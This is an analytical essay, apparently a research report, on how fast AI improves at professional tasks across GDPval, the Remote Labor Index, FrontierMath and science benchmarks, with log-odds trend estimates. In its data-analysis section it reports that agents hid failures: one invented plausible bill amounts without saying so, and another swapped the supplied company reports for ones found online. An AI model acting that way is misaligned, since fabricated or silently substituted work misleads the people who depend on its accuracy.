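A loss on GDPval doesn't always mean the work was unusable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about half as acceptable but weaker than the professional's version. They rated 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that could have done real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23%, they preferred GPT-5's work. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of all its work was unfit for use. Nobody rated the professionals' losing work this way, so there is no equivalent figure for them.

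Someone has to find the unfit work, and that takes time. On average, a professional needs 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

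For GPT-5 this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. With GPT-4o, the expert would have been slower than without AI. Assuming the same times, GPT-5.4's score of 83% would reduce the total to 182 minutes, making the expert 2.2 times as fast as without AI. Even a model that never lost would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. Faster checking would therefore soon matter more than a better model. The calculation leaves out the time that professionals and their supervisors already spend checking work done without AI, and the damage from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

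### What the averages show about occupations

The published breakdowns by occupation, sector and file type date from September 2025. At that point, the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model had low win rates in some other sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* highlighted software development, where experts usually preferred the work of both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models did worse in occupations that depend on long relationships or on working out what a client really wants.

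The later scores are averages over all 44 occupations. Because scores are broken down by occupation for only one date, we cannot estimate how fast they grew in each occupation or rank occupations by their gain in log-odds.

The average still limits how much scores can vary between occupations. If the April score of 84.9% gives each occupation equal weight, the AI can have scored 50% or lower in at most 13 of the 44, and only if it won or tied every comparison in the other 31. It can have scored 25% or lower in at most eight. The best model of September 2025 averaged 47.6%, so scores must have risen since then in most occupations, though the gains could have been several times larger in some than in others.

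A second breakdown would be of limited help because there are only five tasks per occupation. If a model began always winning a task it had always lost, that occupation's win rate would rise by 20 percentage points. Near 50%, this is a gain of 0.8 in log-odds, or about five months of progress at the average pace. The full benchmark has at least 30 tasks per occupation, enough to reduce this kind of error by more than half.

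### Whether coding leads

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI agents with 48 freelancers on 16 computer tasks, with three freelancers per task. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. Scripts checked the results at several points. The findings did not match the pattern that software's long record of rapid progress might suggest, in which AI is best at coding and reaches other office work later.

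| Skill | Tasks | Humans | Average agent | Best agent | Gap between humans and best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2 | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% | 2.7 points |
| Computation and administration | 4 | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% | 4.1 points |
| Data analysis | 4 | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 10.4 points |
| Design | 2 | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% | 26.7 points |
| Engineering | 4 | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% | 50.0 points |

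Wang and colleagues conclude that agents come closest to human quality in writing and data analysis. By their own averages, however, the gap is smallest in computation, at 22 points compared with about 30 for the other two, partly because people did worse at computation. Engineering ranks last by any of these measures.

The engineering tasks involved little new code, though. They included getting a database running, repairing a development setup and reporting how much of a program its tests covered. Agents had trouble configuring the environment and starting servers. ChatGPT Agent struggled to get into the test websites at all, and Manus scored zero. Software development was one of AI's strongest occupations in GDPval, which supplied everything the model needed. The two results suggest that AI's lead in software engineering was limited to writing code.

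The agents wrote programs in 93.8% of cases, even for non-coding work such as slides and logos, while people mostly used visual tools such as PowerPoint. As with desktop work, some of the progress on documents may therefore come from better programming.

A more recent comparison comes from OpenAI, which tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the same five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Gain in log-odds |
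|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Using a computer through its screen | 47.3% | 75.0% | 1.21 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 65.8% | 82.7% | 0.91 |
| GDPval | Professional files | 70.9% | 83.0% | 0.70 |
| Toolathlon | Using many software tools | 46.3% | 54.6% | 0.33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 55.6% | 57.7% | 0.09 |

Software improved least over these three months. Differences this large are evidence against a common rate over short periods, but only weak evidence of lasting differences, because a company can concentrate on office work in one release and on programming in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out between these two models, scored no higher than GPT-5.2 on GDPval. Test settings also affect scores. When OpenAI let GPT-5.3-Codex see screenshots at full resolution, its OSWorld-Verified score rose from 64.7% to 74.0%, an increase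 equal to more than a third of the computer-use gain in the table.

The agents that Wang and colleagues tested are now well behind the frontier. GPT-4o, which powered one of them, won or tied only an eighth of its GDPval comparisons. The tested agents struggled with the engineering tasks largely because they had trouble operating a computer, which newer agents do much better. Agents may therefore have improved more at engineering than at writing since 2025, because they had more room to improve and their main obstacle has shrunk. Running current agents on the same 16 tasks would test this.

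### Writing

Writing results were good in the workflow study, but they came from only two tasks, a job description for new graduates and a quarterly financial report, both of which follow a familiar structure. OpenHands with Claude scored 91.7% on them and ChatGPT Agent scored 33.3%. Wang and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to more open-ended writing, such as books and articles.

Results on GDPval are less favorable. According to The Decoder (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% when the deliverable was plain text, compared with 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint files. GPT-5's win rate on plain text was 22%. Claude's gap between plain text and PowerPoint is 1.7 in log-odds, equivalent to about 11 months of progress at GDPval's average rate.

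Language models may not be worst at plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks in GDPval tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. Layout may also play a part, because experts liked Claude's formatting, which can't help it much in plain text. GDPval also compared AI with professionals who had been doing their jobs for 14 years on average, whereas raters in the survey of job families compared it with an average worker and judged half of its answers at least as good.

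Much professional writing also begins with an unclear request. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of vagueness by shortening GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Experts rated 89% of the original prompts as well specified, so the headline scores mostly measure performance on clear requests.

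### Data analysis

Data analysis includes tasks that suit AI very well, but the mistakes are hard to notice. In the workflow study, agents made calculation errors in 37.5% of their data-analysis attempts, often because they had misread the instructions. One kind of mistake was grouping entries by date without being asked. In another 12.5% of attempts, the agent got stuck looking for the files. When a person found the files for Manus on a task it had failed, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone.

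Some agents also hid their failures. One that could not read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble extracting figures from the company reports it had been given, so it searched for reports online instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this by rewarding agents for producing an output, regardless of how they produced it.

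GDPval may not catch such errors reliably. GPT-5 was better than Claude Opus 4.1 at calculations, yet The Decoder reports that it had a win rate of 36% on Excel files, against 45% for Claude. Experts seem to have given considerable weight to a spreadsheet's appearance and completeness. That is reasonable for a finished document, but checking the totals with a script could reverse the ranking.

The experts' written reasons also support this. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted them by type of failure, and factual errors account for only 2.2% of GPT-5's samples and 2.7% of Claude's. But all the listed failures together account for just 18% and 15% of samples, while the two models lost 61% and 52% of their comparisons. These figures therefore don't give a specific reason for most losses, and the low share of factual errors is weak evidence that the models' numbers were right.

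Newer models are probably much better at both skills, given how far the overall GDPval score has risen. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can draft summaries in a document editor, analyse scientific data and plot the results, but this list does not show how often it succeeds. The most useful test of data analysis would give successive models the same messy files and check every figure in their answers, to show whether they are making fewer mistakes or only producing better-looking spreadsheets.

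## Freelance design, media and data projects

AI now matches or beats professionals on most of GDPval's office files, but it still fails about five out of six freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, many of which require a picture, 3D model, video or sound file. Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025. They work mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. The best score has since risen sixfold, partly because the researchers changed how they run the test.

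### What the judges compare

Each of the 240 projects consists of a client's brief, the files that came with it and the professional's finished work. Most come from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of past jobs. Mazeika and colleagues report medians of 11.5 hours and $200 per project. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects are very large.

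The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The researchers left out work that requires physical labour, a team or conversations with the client, and anything that judges couldn't inspect in a web browser. They also left out most writing categories, because AI could already do many of those jobs. Brand and Burnham note that the index leans towards multimedia work as a result (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026). Leaving out writing makes the automation rate too low as an estimate of the share of all freelance work that AI can do, while leaving out work that requires conversations with clients probably makes it too high.

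Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. A judgment takes 11 minutes on average, partly because judges can stop as soon as they find a fatal flaw.

Judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected a random 97% of the work would agree about as often. The researchers' recheck of every success in the original results is a better safeguard. They also rechecked 50 random comparisons for work that judges had wrongly rejected and found none. With so small a sample, the true share of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, so the real automation rate in 2025 could have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

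### From 6 projects to 38

| Published | Best result or new model | Projects completed | Automation rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% | −3.66 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17% | −3.14 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% | −2.71 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33% | −2.40 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | −1.67 |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Many reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026) and the Center's *AISN #76*, give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluation had covered only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That score is 35 successes out of 218, and it would fall to 14.6% if the remaining 22 of the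 240 projects were counted as failures. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the Center said that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The Center later revised the score to 15.8%, or 38 of 240, which would mean that Fable 5 completed three of the missing 22.

In July, Fable 5 ranked first on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, which listed no newer models. The top score was still 15.80% on 7 September, according to 9am.works, a site about freelance work.

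Epoch AI tests newer models on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting about 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI's averages mix design with other work, such as planning research, and give partial credit, so they can't be used to extend the Remote Labor Index's trend.

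The trend looks slow in percentage points but not in log-odds. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is a gain of 2.0 in log-odds. Manus produced most of its work in June 2025, about a year before Fable 5 did, so the gain averages 0.17 a month, the same pace as on METR's software tasks. Measuring between the two announcements, which were eight months apart, would give 0.25 a month. If the 0.17 pace continued, the rate would reach about 58% after another year, a gain of 42 points compared with 13 in the year before.

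The match with software could be a coincidence. With only six successes at the start, chance alone could put the monthly gain anywhere from roughly 0.09 to 0.24. The researchers also made the test conditions much more favourable during the year.

### Better models or a better setup

| | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | One hour by default in the in-house setup | Up to 24 hours |
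| Spending limit | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Agent software | Ready-made agents such as Manus, or general-purpose setups | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with screen control added |
| Tools | Image, speech and video generators, or a basic Linux desktop | A Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a graphics processor when needed |
| Checking | Mostly left to the agent | A second AI agent reviews the work |

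The higher spending limit probably did little by itself. In 2025 the agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and always stopped before reaching $30, so they handed in bad work with money left over. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work, so it added a critic, a separate agent that opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief. The first agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. This loop gives an agent a reason to spend more than a few dollars.

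Brand and Burnham report that the researchers had already made some of these changes, installing more software and greatly extending the time limit, before they tested Claude Opus 4.5. That model completed nine projects, only three more than Manus, so the extra software and time did not produce a large increase on their own.

The choice of agent software can matter a lot at such low scores. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through typed commands and two when it also had to operate the screen, although a difference of two projects could easily be luck.

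Running an old model in the new setup would best separate the two causes, but the leaderboard lists Opus 4.6 only with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Opus 4.8 completed twice as many projects as Opus 4.6, a gain of 0.74 in log-odds. As a rough allowance, if all of that gain came from the new setup, about 1.25 of the total log-odds gain would remain, or 0.10 a month. That would be slower than the pace for software but still about three times the pace that Mertens and colleagues found for short written answers.

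The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of model progress, because both had the critic and the same tools. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. Fable 5's larger budget helped somewhat, but the Center set it higher because the model costs more per token, so the budget did not buy three times as much work.

People already use agent software such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, and improvements to it also count as progress for anyone who wants work done. The distinction between better software and better models matters for forecasts, because adding a critic, such as the page-checking prompt on GDPval, gives a one-time gain.

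The projects are not yet cheap to automate. If every Fable 5 run reached the $150 cap, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with $600 for Opus 4.8 and an average price of $633 for the professional's work. These are upper limits on the cost of running the models, since most runs finish below the cap. Someone also has to find the acceptable results, which is quick at 11 minutes per comparison as long as most failures are obvious.

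### A ring, an advertisement and a floor plan

The Center for AI Safety uses three projects to illustrate what the newer models can do. No client would accept Fable 5's work on any of them, but the projects show more improvement than the pass-or-fail scores do.

In the ring project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone, which is pointed at both ends, in place of its rectangular emerald-cut one. The agent gets a reference photo and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring is far better than those of earlier models and looks convincing at first, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude and rounded, and a jeweller would have to redo them.

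The advertisement is a 60-second animation for a tree-care company, and the only input file is a recorded voiceover. The agent has to invent the scenes, draw them in a flat graphic style and time them to the speech. Newer models produce smoother movement that follows the audio more closely. In 2025, by contrast, some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

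The floor plan project starts from a scanned property plan, site photos and measurements. The client wants a clean plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. A professional took 22 hours to do the work, according to Brand and Burnham. The newer AI models drew more accurate plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5 did best. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

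All three projects require several things to be consistent. The picture of a ring has to match a model that someone could manufacture, and the bathroom in the image has to fit the measured room. Image generators can make good-looking pictures that don't meet this requirement. Mazeika and colleagues found inconsistencies between files in 14.8% of the AI's deliverables in 2025, such as a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. More basic problems were more common, with 45.6% of deliverables being of poor quality, 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% containing corrupted files. A deliverable could have several of these problems.

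The available software may also limit what agents can do. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktops used in the test, so agents must use less capable alternatives. The 2025 setup for typed commands also steered agents towards a video generator that had trouble rendering text. Garbled captions in an animation could therefore come from the generator rather than the model that planned the video.

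### Results by category

The researchers have not published automation rates for each category, but they do describe individual successes and failures. The project counts below are rounded from percentages in an article about the index on the website Neurohive:

| Kind of work | Projects | Examples of success | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 31 | None named | Videos cut far too short |
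| 3D modelling | 29 | None named | The ring's crude prongs |
| Graphic design | 26 | Halloween advertisements for a food company | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Game development | 24 | None named | Games that work but look unprofessional |
| Audio | 24 | Sound effects, separating vocals from music | Robotic voiceovers |
| Architecture | 17 | None named | Floor plans that don't match the client's sketches |
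| Data work | Not given | Interactive charts, collecting data from websites | None named |

AI did best on projects that produced a single image, a sound clip or a program, and worse on those where it had to check a 3D object from several sides, watch a video through or play a game. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development. The data projects that succeeded mostly involved writing code, which is also the method agents favour for desktop and office work.

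These examples can't show which category is improving fastest. The average category has about ten projects. At the overall success rates, a category of that size would average 0.25 successes in 2025 and 1.6 in mid-2026. Even if Fable 5 were equally good at every category, about four of the 23 would have no successes by chance.

Even video, the largest category, has too few projects to measure how fast AI is improving. If successes rose from one of 31 projects to five, the gain in log-odds would be 1.8, with a margin of error of about ±2.2, so the true pace could be zero or twice that of software. To compare video with data work, the researchers would need perhaps a hundred projects in each.

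*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Upwork's own benchmark, has results by category, though for simpler jobs. It uses real jobs from Upwork, and experienced freelancers grade the AI's work. An agent completes a job only if its work meets every criterion. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* reports completion rates from 4% to 68%, depending on the category and the model. Web and software development ranked first and data science second. Administrative support ranked last on average, and two of the three models completed only 6% of those jobs.

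This order conflicts with the workflow study by Wang and colleagues, where agents came closest to people in computation and administration and did worst in engineering. The two studies used different tasks and standards, and either difference could change the order. A single ranking of occupations by AI performance is therefore fragile, even without estimating growth.

The Upwork figures also show how much the measured success rate depends on which jobs are tested. Upwork says that almost all the jobs in a related index cost less than $500, and that simple jobs like these account for under 6% of the value of work on its platform. GPT-5 struggled even with these jobs, and it completed only 1.7% of the larger, mostly visual projects in the Remote Labor Index.

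### Why no time horizon fits

A time horizon would put freelance design on the same scale as software. Professionals reported how long they had worked on 84% of the projects, so the data for one seem to be available. But the Center for AI Safety found that, for the models it tested, success stays flat or rises slightly as the time professionals spent increases.

As with the text-based tasks, a slope this close to zero makes the horizon meaningless. Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of the projects, which have a median length of 11.5 hours. Its 50% horizon would be about 1.7 hours with METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling, but four millionths of a second with a slope of 0.05. If success rises with length, the log-odds formula implies that Fable 5 would do better on a project lasting years than on one lasting an afternoon.

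Even with only 38 successes, the relation would probably not look flat if the true slope were as steep as the one in software. Given how widely the project lengths vary, that many successes would determine the slope to within about 0.2 per doubling in either direction, so a slope of 0.6 would be easy to see. A slight decline, such as the 0.08 per doubling in the study of text-based tasks, could still be hidden. Errors in the reported hours would also flatten the slope, but the hours can't be mostly noise because they track the projects' prices closely (a correlation of 0.785 with both on logarithmic scales).

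The Center gives examples of jobs whose difficulty for AI doesn't match the time they take people. Transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a skilled person, but AI can't do either. Digital art and coding can take a person hours, and current models finish them in minutes. Brand and Burnham add that multimedia projects take people a long time partly because they involve many fiddly details. One of the longest public projects, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five short animations, took 60 hours. Much of that time goes into adjustments that a program could make almost instantly if the AI agent could see what needed adjusting.

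Project length might still matter within a category. A three-minute animation could well be harder for AI than a 30-second one, even if both are harder than a month of data entry. Pooling the categories would hide this effect if many projects in AI's worst categories are short. With only about ten projects per category, the sample is too small to test this.

The index therefore provides a gain in log-odds but no doubling time. It can show whether AI is improving as fast on a fixed set of design projects as on a fixed set of software tasks, but not how many months design is behind, because there is no project length at which AI design is as reliable as AI programming was on some earlier date.

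### Why the automated judge was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both pieces of work in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its strictness using four earlier models, until its overall acceptance rate was close to the 3.3% that people had given them. They then tried it on two newer models:

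| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The AI judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's project deliverables and people accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong.

The Center's explanation is that judging a design requires the same skills as making one. To notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, a judge has to open the 3D file, rotate the model and compare it with the image. An agent that can't operate the software well will look at the picture and approve it. Early models often produced obviously bad work, such as empty files and childlike drawings, so a judge could reject most of it without looking closely. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, and their remaining flaws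 are harder to find.

The critic may have made the problem worse. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 revised their work until another AI agent had no more objections or the money ran out. This removes only the flaws that AI reviewers notice. A judge that misses the same flaws as the critic would be too lenient, even if it had been accurate on work from agents without a critic. The Center could test this by having the judge grade work from the same models with and without the critic.

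The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it would have made progress seem about twice as fast. Between the earlier models and Opus 4.8, the log-odds of acceptance rose by about 1.0 when people judged the work and by 2.0 when the AI did. The same error could affect other tests of visual or professional work that rely on AI graders, including Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, which has used Gemini 3 Pro to compare models' work.

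## Scientific and mathematical work

In much of mathematics and some of science, a computer can check the answer, so overly generous judges are less of a problem than in design. The bigger problem is that the tests become too easy for AI. In 2025, METR could still estimate time horizons for expert science questions, but models now answer nearly all of those questions correctly. Growth now has to be measured on harder work, such as research mathematics, scientific computing and analysis of biological data, where AI's progress is very uneven.

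### Expert questions near the ceiling

OpenAI lists scores for six recent models from three companies on GPQA Diamond, a set of roughly 200 multiple-choice questions, and all the scores are between 92.6% and 96.0%.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3% on one benchmark, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%, but a difference this small is a poor guide to ability. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, Fable 5.1 scores 87.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 22.0%, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch AI's results.

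As on OSWorld, faulty questions distort measured gains most when scores are close to 100%. The GPQA Diamond score rose from 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of about three questions and a gain of 0.3 in log-odds. If 3% of the questions had wrong official answers that no model would give, the gain on the valid questions would be 0.9. If 4% did, Astra's score on the valid questions would be perfect and the gain would be infinite.

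Task length does not always predict whether a model will succeed. METR found that GPT-4 Turbo did worse on questions that take experts longer, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well regardless of how long the questions take. This may be because the few questions a strong model still fails are mostly faulty, and faulty questions can be of any length.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 43 problems, two of them public. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Models can run Python code and must submit a short program that returns the answer, so the benchmark tests their ability to find a result but not to write a proof. There is no human completion rate to compare the models with.

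In June 2026, Epoch AI fixed or removed faulty problems, which made up 42% of the whole benchmark and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. It also ran an older model, GPT-5 Pro, on the corrected version, which gives the series a starting point:

| Model | Date | Old version | Corrected version | Log-odds, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | 19.5% | −1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19% | Not available | Not available |
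| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 39.6% (Pro version) | About 75% | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | Not available | 88% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Not available | 97.6% | 3.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | Not available | 100% | Infinite |

GPT-5 Pro's old score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Gemini 3 Pro's from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The corrected scores for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

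The faulty problems had made progress look slower. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the log-odds rose by 1.5 on the old version and by 2.5 on the corrected one, even though the later score on the old version came from the more powerful Pro model.

On the corrected version, scores have risen by 0.4 to 0.5 log-odds a month since GPT-5 Pro, depending on which later model ends the series. That is about 5 a year, compared with 2 a year on METR's software tasks. With only 41 private problems, the gain from GPT-5 Pro to Fable 5 could vary by chance from about 0.27 to 0.57 a month, but even the low end is faster than the gain on the software tasks.

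Leaked answers are unlikely to explain much of the rise. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, which could have helped its models. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 95% without that access.

A faster gain in log-odds doesn't prove that the mathematics horizon is growing faster, because the doubling time also depends on the length slope. With a slope of 1.4 per doubling, as on LiveCodeBench, and a gain of 0.42 a month, the horizon would double every 3.3 months, close to the 3.6 months for software. With a slope of 1.0, it would double about every 75 days, the rate Holmes and Schmitt found on Project Euler. The FrontierMath results are therefore consistent with faster growth in mathematics, but Project Euler is better evidence for it.

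AI progress in mathematics and software sped up at about the same time. In April 2026, Epoch AI combined several mathematics benchmarks into one index and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were improving two to three times as fast as other models. It found a similar speed-up in METR's software horizons. It found none on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A new training method can evidently speed up progress in several domains at once without doing so in all of them.

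### Counting solved problems

Mathematics also has a long record of unsolved problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months during the recent wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The best-known recent case is the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the help of Claude.

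At an annual rate, 32 in six months is 16 times the earlier record and at least 68 times the average since 1992. But these ratios don't measure how much faster AI is improving. People have already tried each problem on the list and failed, so AI solves none of them until it can do something the best mathematicians couldn't. After that, the count can rise very quickly even if AI improves at a steady pace. At FrontierMath's pace of 0.4 in log-odds a month, AI would go from solving 1% of a list to solving 32% in about ten months. Even at the software pace, it would take less than two years.

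Ranking problems by mentions may also exaggerate the contrast with the past. A problem that stays open for decades collects more mentions than one solved after five years, so the list probably favours problems that people found unusually hard. It also favours much-discussed problems, which AI users attempt more often than obscure ones.

The number of problems attempted is known for one large batch of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372 of them, or 9%. Of those 372, the model fully solved 63% (about 6% of all the problems it tried) and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which costs very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

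OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, which shows how much the rate depends on the problems and the effort spent on them. Results on the 4,000 problems exist for only one date so far. OpenAI could measure growth by giving the same problems to each new model with the same computing budget.

Only 21% of the October results are counterexamples, so the new results are not mainly lucky finds of a single example that disproves a conjecture. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

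Any count of AI results also depends on how much human help it allows. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a set of about 50 unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. Originally, a problem counted as solved by AI only if AI had worked entirely on its own. In August, Epoch AI credited people with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, an object in algebra, although they had worked with AI. One of them had said that the human and AI contributions probably could not be clearly separated. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but people directed it.

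As recently as August, older lists of open problems showed weaker evidence of acceleration. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked several. People had been solving just under two problems a year from a list of 100 kept by the mathematician Ben Green. In 2026, mathematicians and AI had solved two more and half of another. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, 17 had been solved, none with credit to AI.

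For the larger collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős, it is hard to say how much faster the current pace of solutions is than normal. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the website that tracks them between January 2024 and August 2025. But mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, and the website's editors only later found or verified the solutions. Quanta also reports an unexplained rise in solutions in 2024, before AI was making many contributions.

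No count of this kind can keep growing for long. If AI solved 32% of the remaining problems on djbinder's list every six months, it would solve 22 in the next half-year and 15 in the one after, even though its success rate stayed the same. New problems can refill the list, but Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, warns that people are mining good problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent endless questions, such as asking for a very distant digit of pi, but few would teach mathematicians anything.

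### Scientific work on a computer

Much scientific work consists of writing programs, analysing data and using specialised software. OpenAI tested two successive models on several benchmarks of this kind, as well as on mathematics and software. The models came out less than three months apart, so the last column multiplies the gain by four:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds | Per year |
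|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software tasks done by typed commands | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| GeneBench Pro | Analysis of genetic data | 32.3% | 37.1% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% | 0.08 | 0.3 |
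| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| LifeSciBench | Life-science research | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.02 | 0.1 |

These yearly rates are too noisy to use as forecasts, because each comes from a single release. But Astra gained far more on scientific computing than on any of the three biology and chemistry benchmarks.

Anthropic's models also improved sharply at scientific computing. On the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, a gain of 1.4 in log-odds. The upgrade hardly improved performance on expert questions. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, rose from 63.8% to 65.0%, a gain of 0.05 in log-odds.

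I would be more careful about concluding that AI is improving slowly at biology. Scores on DeepSWE rose as little as scores on MedChemBench, and that doesn't show that AI progress in software has stalled. The biology and chemistry benchmarks also have no human scores for comparison. If experts working under the same conditions would score 65% on LifeSciBench, a model at 60% would have little room to improve, whereas an expert score of 95% would make the flat result real evidence of slow progress. GeneBench Pro is more informative because a score of 37% probably leaves plenty of room to improve, and the gain there was modest.

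Optimisation does not clearly fit a natural explanation for the contrast, which is that AI improves fastest where a program can check the answer. A program can check whether a new version of a chess engine wins more games, or whether code that trains a small AI model finishes sooner. Yet in August 2026, *Q* found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of progress on such tasks.

The chess engine Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of the gain was credited to AI. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI's five contributions accounted for only a small share of the total improvement. The record for the theoretical speed of multiplying large matrices had barely improved since 2010. Automatic checking alone therefore isn't enough to produce rapid progress.

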